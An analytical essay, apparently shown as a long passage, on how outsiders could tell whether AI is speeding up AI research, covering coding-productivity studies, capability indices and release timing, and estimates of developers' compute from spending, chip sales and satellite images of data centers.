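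The 741% increase means 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same multiple as Anthropic's, but releases barely rose. This counts against Kwa's argument, which assumes that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which is close to a strict bottleneck. Their elasticity measures something different from Kwa's, and they treat the exercise as suggestive. But if Anthropic's staff use coding agents as GitHub's developers do, Kwa's figure for the labor speedup is too high.

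App stores provide a further check. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, a stand-in for use. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

Unlike these programmers, a frontier developer releases only a few large models a year. Faster research should make each model better rather than increase the number of releases, so a count of releases would miss the improvement. The study also covers mostly public projects and can measure quality only indirectly. It is good evidence that gains shrink between the early and late stages of work, but its ratio of 180 to 30 doesn't carry over to AI research.

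The share of coding gains that reaches finished software is also likely to change. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, while autonomous agents also open pull requests, and they increased pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over later stages of development. An outsider who applies a fixed discount to a developer's coding gains could therefore miss when more of those gains start to reach finished software.

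### Gains that end up elsewhere

Some research gains never appear as a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and less with designing new networks. A developer that halves the cost of serving a model can lower its prices, keep the profit, or move the freed chips to research. Of these, the public would notice only the lower prices, which competition or cheaper hardware could also explain.

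Other gains go into internal tools and postponed repairs. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes didn't free up four years of an engineer's time for the next model.

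Some research effort also goes to safety. Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, so even a large speedup on this research problem may not have changed anything that customers use.

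Most research ideas fail, and faster researchers can test and discard more of them each month. Discarding a bad idea keeps it out of an expensive training run but results in no product. A successful idea reaches the public as one of many changes in a model, and developers rarely say what effect each change had.

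## Benchmarks and release dates as late signals

When a research gain does make a model better, test scores are usually the first public evidence. But no single benchmark can track the pace of progress for long. Almost every model fails a hard new test at first, and Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, or stop separating the best models, within one to three years. A capability index addresses this problem by combining many benchmarks' results on one scale.

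### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, its difficulty and its steepness, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Together they give the score to expect:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

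On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 should score 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 88%, and one at 160 98%. A computer searches for the capability, difficulty and steepness values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable capability values if other models' results link the tests.

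*Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI's guide to its scale of model capabilities, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It says a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive at any level. Analysts therefore use the slope of scores over time to judge the speed of research. If models gain 15 points one year and 30 the next, developers seem to have made twice as much progress in the second year. Epoch adds that only changes in the slope are informative, not the slope itself.

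Even changes in the ECI depend on its formula. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, whose intervals also come from modeling assumptions. A different formula might stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, so a claim that the ECI is rising "twice as fast" is less solid than the same claim about a car's speed.

### The acceleration of 2024

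Epoch AI used the index to check whether progress had sped up. It took the 17 models that set a new record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025, and looked for the date when the trend in their scores changed most clearly. The best fit puts the change on April 8, 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterward, almost twice as fast. Both estimates have large uncertainty. The 90% interval for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date covers 17 months.

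Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and to the reinforcement learning used to train them. The three measures that showed it rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth is built from a benchmark called WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the models before them.

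OpenAI's models show how much this kind of training can add. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had about the same pretraining loss, 0.904. On Anthropic's index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. Automation of AI research is a poor explanation for a change in 2024, because coding agents could not yet speed up research much.

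Epoch's first analysis used data up to December 2025, 20 months after the change in trend it found. Although the change was large and affected public models, outsiders needed that long to measure it with any confidence.

### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose a developer's research speed doubles overnight, and its models go from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30, an extra 1.25 points a month. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is about 6 points wide, from 159.3 to 165.8. If a model must score 6 points above the old trend before analysts can rule out noise, the doubling takes 6 ÷ 1.25 = 4.8 months to show. Epoch's forecast for early December 2026 implies a similar threshold, because the top of its 90% range for the next record model is 6.2 points above the trend.

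The release gap adds to this delay. If the public gets each model three months after staff do, outsiders get their evidence about eight months after the change. By then, the internal models have gained 20 points, compared with 10 at the old pace.

A smaller speedup takes much longer to detect. A speedup of 1.2, Greenblatt's guess for overall progress, would raise the pace from 15 points a year to 18, and the extra quarter point a month would take two years to add up to 6 points. A gradual change is also harder to see. If the pace climbs evenly from 15 to 30 over a year, the extra gain reaches 6 points only after almost 11 months. Epoch AI concedes that the test in the Rosetta Stone paper looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more continuous. Analysts can reduce the noise by averaging several models, but then they have to wait for several releases.

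### The Mythos Preview jump

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the straight line that Anthropic's scores for its own models had followed for about two years. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, takes its title from one way of measuring the jump. If the line bends at Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, Anthropic's estimate of the slope rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, so two months at the new rate equal 8.6 months at the old one. If the line bends at the previous model, Opus 4.5, the slope rises by a factor of only 1.86. The essay also estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose by about 8 points, a gain that used to take roughly six months.

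All these figures depend on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the same 8 points would have implied half the speed.

One of several possible causes of the jump is the model's size. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded on July 3, Wiblin repeats a rumor that Mythos has about five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as the Opus models. Larger models tend to perform better, so the jump may only show that Anthropic trained a model of this size earlier than past trends would suggest. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos could still have taken more.

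Anthropic credited a research advance. It said it had interviewed the people involved and that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It also admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. Outside reviewers saw more of the details, but everyone else has to take the explanation on trust.

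Anthropic may also have tuned the model to its own benchmarks. Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't run, and the essay suggests the company may optimize more heavily for these. Finally, AI assistance may have contributed more than Anthropic's interviews revealed, although the models available during the work were weaker than Mythos.

These explanations predict different things about the next models. If the cause was a larger model or a single breakthrough, scores should jump once and then rise at the old rate. Tuning should raise scores on Anthropic's index much more than on other people's tests. If the cause was AI assistance, scores should keep rising at the faster rate, because the new model would speed up work on its successors.

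Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic placed it about 1 point above the old trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This was a weak test of AI assistance because staff had been able to use Mythos for only seven weeks. Fable 5, the June release based on Mythos, was a better test. Wiblin found that progress in the two months before its release had returned to about its old rate, even though staff were using Mythos heavily. Wiblin took this as support for the larger-model explanation but warned that two data points could not settle the question.

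Epoch's public index has no score for Mythos Preview, and it puts Fable 5 only half a point above the industry-wide trend. Anthropic's earlier public models had been 2 to 4 points below that trend in 2026, so Fable 5 was a large step for Anthropic. But someone watching only the industry's best score would have seen nothing unusual.

The slower pace didn't last. On Anthropic's December chart, its public models gained 7.5 points between June and September, a rate of nearly 30 points a year. METR, which could include internal models, measured a slope about 1.9 times the earlier one. Wiblin's reading, reasonable in July, was out of date by November.

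A lasting rise in the rate of benchmark gains is consistent with AI assistance, but also with a late gain from reinforcement learning. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread opened in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't accelerate that year, but did by a similar amount in late 2025. The 2025 acceleration could therefore be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. Epoch's scores support the timing. Anthropic's best public model gained about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The scores alone can't show whether reinforcement learning or automated research caused the increase.

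### When tests run out

An index also needs tests that the best models still fail. On the invented benchmark above, a rise in capability from 160 to 170 moves the score only from 98% to 99.8%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a general knowledge test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

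METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its time horizon. Adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. METR could not measure time horizons reliably beyond about 16 hours.

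Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, approached the maximum even faster. The best score was about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The next model can improve on that score by at most 2.4 percentage points, however much better it is.

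Harder tests take time and money to build. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long a task takes a person, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update with much longer tasks, appeared on November 20, more than nine months after Opus 4.6. So for most of 2026, the best-known measure of AI progress could not show precisely how fast the best models were improving.

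METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models can therefore improve quickly on coding and mathematics benchmarks while having little ability to choose what to research.

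### What release dates add

Release dates are easier to collect than scores, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster research. A developer whose models gain 15 points a year can release a 7.5-point improvement every six months or a 2.5-point improvement every two months. The second schedule has three times as many releases, with no change in the research.

More frequent releases can also make scores appear to rise faster. The best public model is on average three months old when releases come every six months, and one month old when they come every two. Switching from the first schedule to the second gives the public a one-time gain of two months of progress, or 2.5 points. Epoch checked for this effect by drawing a smooth line between releases and still found an acceleration.

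Anthropic's Opus models are a real example. The scores and dates come from Epoch's table.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous Opus | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 | 144.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 | 150.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 | 155.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 | 155.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 | 157.7 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 | 161.6 |

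In the six months after Opus 4.1, Anthropic released two Opus models and the line's score rose 10.5 points. In the five and a half months after Opus 4.6, it released three and the score rose 6.6 points. Each score is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points either way, so progress in the Opus line may not have slowed. The releases came closer together, but the scores don't show faster progress.

Sales pressure probably explains some of the release timing. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In July, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all launched models within two days. It is more likely that companies time their launches around each other than that separate research programs finish together. OpenAI's July launch included three versions of GPT-5.6, the best of which scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro from April.

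A lull in benchmark scores is just as hard to interpret. When Epoch collected its data on September 1, no model in its table had beaten Fable 5's June score, although the trend predicted a gain of about 3 points. Epoch had not yet scored Fable 5.1, which came out in August. That month, Anthropic's staff also got an internal model that scored almost 6 points higher than Fable 5 on the company's own index.

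A pause between releases can mean that research has stalled, that a long training run is under way, or that a finished model has failed a safety review, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. If OpenAI had said nothing about shelving that model, outsiders would have seen only a longer wait for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

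## Estimating a developer's compute from spending, chips and buildings

A new data center can speed up a developer's progress without any help from AI, so anyone trying to explain a rise in scores needs to know how much compute the developer had. Evidence about compute also arrives earlier than scores, because a large data center takes months to build and satellites can photograph the construction before any model trains there.

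Analysts estimate a developer's compute from its spending, the chips that manufacturers sell, and the buildings that house the chips. Because developers use many kinds of chip, analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and its peak speed is 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with 2.5 times that peak speed counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.

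### Spending

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. For a developer like this, an analyst can divide the yearly bill by the price of an hour's use:

average H100-equivalents = yearly bill / (price per H100-equivalent hour × 8,760 hours)

Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, enough to rent about 910,000 H100-equivalents all year at an assumed price of $2 an hour each. OpenAI has also disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers, from which Epoch AI estimates that it had 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. If the total grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also found that estimates from spending and electrical capacity broadly agree.

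Estimating compute from spending requires knowing the price per chip-hour. According to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity in Memphis. (SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI.) At $2 per H100-hour, that $15 billion a year would rent about 856,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic gets all of the Colossus 1 data center, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 276,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Unless outsiders know how large that part is, they can't tell whether Anthropic rented another 580,000 H100-equivalents or agreed to a much higher price, which Epoch thinks is possible.

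Yearly spending totals also hide changes during the year. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's year-end capacity at around 70% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's spending rose steeply late in the year, though the memo is a rival's estimate. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

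For companies that own their data centers, analysts start from the capital spending in financial filings. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center estimates assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (the power for computing hardware, excluding cooling). Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined $413 billion of capital spending in 2025. At Epoch's assumed cost, that would pay for about 11 gigawatts. This is an upper limit, because the spending also covered ordinary cloud servers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses.

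SpaceX's filing is more useful because it separates AI from rockets and satellites. The company spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, enough for about 200 megawatts at Epoch's cost per megawatt. Between mid-January and early April, Epoch's estimate of Colossus 2's capacity rose by about 250 megawatts. The two figures are close partly by luck, since companies may pay for equipment long before or after it starts running.

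A cost figure can also leave out the chips, which are the most expensive part. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The draft figure probably excluded the chips, because that benchmark, about $11 million per megawatt, is close to Epoch's $12 million for construction alone. Morningstar infers that Anthropic's rent would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month, but Epoch's estimate for the same two clusters, chips included, is $18.6 billion, or about 15 months of rent.

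### Chip sales

Chip sales give a total for the whole industry, which analysts then try to divide among developers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses each manufacturer's revenue, typical prices, company disclosures and analysts' reports to estimate how many chips it has delivered. Most of the database's 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times it.

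Estimates of chip sales are best for Nvidia, which discloses the most. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 550,000 H100 and H200 chips in the first quarter of 2024, with a range of 467,000 to 647,000. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in the same quarter, the range is 6,250 to 25,000, and Epoch warns against taking that range too literally. Amazon's Trainium chips are the hardest to count. Large data centers full of them set a minimum, but the central estimates depend on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

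Google and Amazon design these custom chips mainly for their own data centers, so analysts have no ordinary sales figures. Epoch AI estimates shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, from the financial results of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was 65% more than in the previous quarter, but counting chips understates the growth in computing power, because Google was moving to a more powerful chip. The combined computing power of the TPUs shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

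Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of chips sold each quarter by all manufacturers has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a dip in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of how useful chips are for research. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its computing power in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI bases the agent figure on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model works through a long task. A developer whose researchers rely heavily on agents may therefore gain more from new chips than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

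Chips take time to start working after they are sold. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in use by then if chips start running three months after sale, and about 12 million if they take six months. OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute was 11% if the delay was three months and 15% if it was six. The delay varies among buyers and over time. In May 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported installing chips "within weeks". Nvidia may also record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, before any cloud company has them.

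### Buildings

A data center's size is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points to the massive chillers that keep billions of dollars of equipment from overheating. Modern AI data centers have so much cooling equipment that some of it stands outside, around the buildings or on the roof. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which help distinguish a data center from a warehouse.

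Epoch finds sites through news reports, company announcements, permits and social media. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the area, found a large patch of cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon data center in Indiana. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when builders clear land and put up buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, Epoch buys commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.

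Epoch then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and converts the total into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. Satellite images of one building at the Nebraska site that Epoch AI calls *Google Omaha* show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

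Permits can also indicate how much power a data center needs. Builders usually need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application gives their number and size. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have less backup than that. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave a total facility power of between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147.

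Epoch's cooling model gave almost perfect estimates in the two cases where the cooling capacity was known. Elsewhere, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. But Epoch had adjusted the model partly to fit this reference data, so errors at new sites may be larger. Overall, Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

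An estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to follow growth in compute from year to year. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it grows by a factor of 1.4 every three months. An outsider with such an estimate could be fairly sure that OpenAI's compute had grown a lot over a year, but not that its growth had sped up in the latest quarter.

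Larger errors happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch's model at first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because Epoch had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model can't estimate the power of Amazon's standard data centers at all because they have no obvious fans outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

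Epoch's database is also missing many sites. Epoch estimates that it covers 46% of the world's working AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Data centers below about 100 megawatts are the hardest to find, and together they could hold a lot of compute.

Trackers can disagree about the same sites. *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, but according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, it sells its model to companies and doesn't publish it, so outsiders can't check its answer the way they can check Epoch's.

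### The calculation for Colossus 2

Two formulas convert a site's power into the number of operations its chips can do:

chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of the server and other equipment

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's IT power at 946 megawatts since June 2026, enough for 473,000 chips at roughly 2 kilowatts each. SpaceX's filing gives better numbers: a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 megawatts, a second of 110,000 GB300 processors using 220, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300 processors using over 400. The total is about 440,000 chips, which works out to 2.15 kilowatts each using Epoch's estimate of IT power.

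The 110,000 processors in the filing must be single GPUs, the processors that do the AI computing. At 210 megawatts in total, each uses 1.9 kilowatts, which is about right for one GPU with its share of the server and too little for two. Nvidia's product names could otherwise cause a twofold error, because one GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs.

Epoch derived its figure of 946 megawatts from the filing, so the filing can't confirm it. The server power in the filing adds up to 830 megawatts, which Epoch multiplied by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment. The independent evidence is lower, since Epoch estimates that the cooling equipment visible in June could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power supply about 900. If cooling was the limit, the site could run about 395,000 chips at once.

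Each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so 440,000 of them can do 2.2 × 10^21. At peak speed all day (86,400 seconds), they would do 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Real work is slower because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Epoch gives no utilization rate for the site. At an assumed 40%, the site could do 7.6 × 10^25 operations a day, and at 20%, 3.8 × 10^25.

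The estimate also depends on the type of arithmetic, because a chip does roughly half as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's data sheets normally give a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the arithmetic, which is twice the speed that applies to most work. An analyst who used that number without halving it would overestimate the developer's compute by a factor of two.

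At 40% utilization, all of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. Kaplan has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Even with a perfect estimate of a developer's total compute, outsiders would therefore learn little about how large its training runs are.

In early 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI's researchers replied with a satellite image showing only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Using the later filing, Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power that January at 239 megawatts. Musk's figure was about four times that estimate, and the cooling capacity was about one and a half times. Builders can install coolers before the chips arrive, so cooling capacity is better used as an upper limit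 than as a measure of what is running.

Other outside counts still differ. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, gives roughly 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2, a quarter more than the filing supports.

### From a building to a developer

Sites with similar power can have very different amounts of compute, and the owner is often not the user. The table combines Epoch's estimates for five data centers.

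| Data center | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW | Main chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | Nvidia B200, B300 | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 | Amazon Trainium | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 812 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | Anthropic |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 840 | Google TPUs | Google DeepMind (speculative) |
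| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 476 | Huawei Ascend | Not listed |

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2 first by computing power, because Nvidia's recent chips do more computation per watt. When analysts don't know which chips a site contains, they have to guess from its owner and opening date.

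Anthropic uses three of the sites in the table and owns none of them. An analyst who assigned chips to their owners would credit SpaceXAI with all of Colossus 1, although Anthropic has rented the whole site since May 2026. Colossus 2 is harder because it has several tenants. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* lists two besides Anthropic. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used the site to train its Composer model, and the startup Reflection AI got access in June. Satellite images don't show how the tenants split the chips, and a new contract can change the split overnight without any construction.

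Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also gives these estimates of how much compute each developer was using at the end of 2025, whether it owned the chips or rented them. The estimates include compute for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
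| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its compute was in two well-studied data centers. The ranges are widest for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, whose parent companies own many chips but use a lot of them for other things. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also serves Gemini models to companies. DeepMind shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. Better satellite images would not show how the parent companies divide their compute. The ranges are too wide to show whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more compute.

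Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control, so estimates of OpenAI's compute also depend on whether they include those chips. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

Counting announced projects can inflate a developer's total much more. Quartz reported in May 2026 that OpenAI's Stargate program had about 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, while OpenAI had ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts in use. Plans can also change. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity of any site Epoch tracks, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028, but work on its second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch therefore includes planned data centers only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

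Outsiders still get useful warning from construction. At Colossus 2, builders began clearing land in February 2025, and the first cluster was running by about October. Someone following images of the site had about eight months to prepare for its effect on AI progress, but could not have known that much of its compute would go to Anthropic.

### Chinese developers and chips abroad

Estimates for Chinese developers have further problems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled more than 500 systems worldwide from public data, which works only as long as owners or journalists publish information about them. Power is also a poor guide to compute when a data center uses Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power (170 megawatts) but only 7% of its compute. An analyst who assumed it used Nvidia's latest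 chips would overestimate its compute about 2.5-fold.

American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so some buyers get them illegally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that lawmakers are worried about intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Senators also questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls.

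Nvidia's sales records aren't enough to establish where its chips end up. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports Huang's explanation that Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. Smugglers can divert a machine after Nvidia has recorded an ordinary sale to a manufacturer elsewhere.

Epoch estimates from customs records and domestic production that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If smugglers moved 1% of the world's AI compute from the United States to China without any record, China would have about a tenth more than estimated, while the American figure would be only slightly too high. The error for a single Chinese developer could be far larger, since one hidden shipment might be a big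 part of its supply. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's chips were open to this kind of error in early 2025.

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips by renting them remotely in another country. The fifth-largest data center by power that Epoch tracks, at 473 megawatts, is in Malaysia. Satellite images and customs records can help establish how many chips a site like that contains, but an outsider would need the contracts or the operator's records to learn which developers rent them.

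## Why software progress leaves little physical trace

Even a complete list of a developer's chips, at home and abroad, would not show how fast its models can improve, because better methods get more out of the same chips. A new network design or a cleaner set of training text can bring a model to the same capability with a fraction of the operations. Analysts combine hardware and methods in a measure called effective compute:

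effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is measured against the methods of an earlier date. If training a model to a given level of performance takes a sixth of the operations it would have taken a year ago, efficiency has risen sixfold.

Suppose a developer's physical compute grows 2.5-fold in a year and its software becomes six times as efficient. Its effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. If AI doubles the speed of software research, so that the developer makes two years of efficiency gains in one, efficiency rises 36-fold (6 × 6) and effective compute rises 90-fold. The developer buys the same chips and puts them in the same buildings in both cases, so satellite images, permits and sales figures look the same.

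The faster growth would be easier to see from outside if it came from hardware. If efficiency rose only sixfold, the developer would need 15 times as many chips by the end of the year to grow as fast. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, and 15 times that is more than 28 gigawatts. The outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites had OpenAI reaching only 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

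In the slower case, efficiency accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in effective compute, which matches Greenblatt's estimate for real AI progress. If that estimate is right, most AI progress comes from efficiency gains, which outsiders can't photograph.

### Estimating efficiency from outside

Ho and colleagues published the sixfold estimate in December 2025. As Epoch AI explains the approach, analysts combine models' capability scores with data on their training compute, then estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute. They credit the rest to better software.

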